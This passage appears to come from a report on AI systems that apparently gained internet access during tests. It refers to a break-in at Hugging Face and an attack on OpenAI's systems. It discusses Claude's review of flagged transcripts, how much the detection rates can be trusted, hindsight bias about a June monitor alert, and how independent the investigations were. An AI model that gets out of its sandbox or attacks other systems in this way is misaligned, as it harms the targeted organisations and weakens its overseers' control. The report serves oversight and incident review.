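Searching old transcripts can find cases that people missed at the time. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for possible internet access. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but a fairly weak search could also have found all four. If the four cases are treated as independent, the true detection rate could be as low as 47%, by the same calculation as for the replays.

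The 27 June alert looks clearer now than it did then because everyone knows that a break-in followed two weeks later. To judge the decision fairly, one would need to know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If a company received 500 such alerts a year and only one preceded a break-in, stopping every time would be worthwhile only if a break-in did more harm than about 500 interrupted tests. That could easily be true of an attack on another company, but it is less obvious than it seems in hindsight. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor would have given a day's warning also benefits from hindsight, because the company expanded its monitoring after studying this incident.

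Much of the evidence comes from the organisations involved. AISI investigated its own test, and Anthropic assessed its own model's part in it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was more independent, and METR received no payment apart from free model access. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report and limited it to 30 direct quotations of raw reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation process or the attack on OpenAI's own systems, so the account of who saw the June and July alerts and what they decided comes only from OpenAI.
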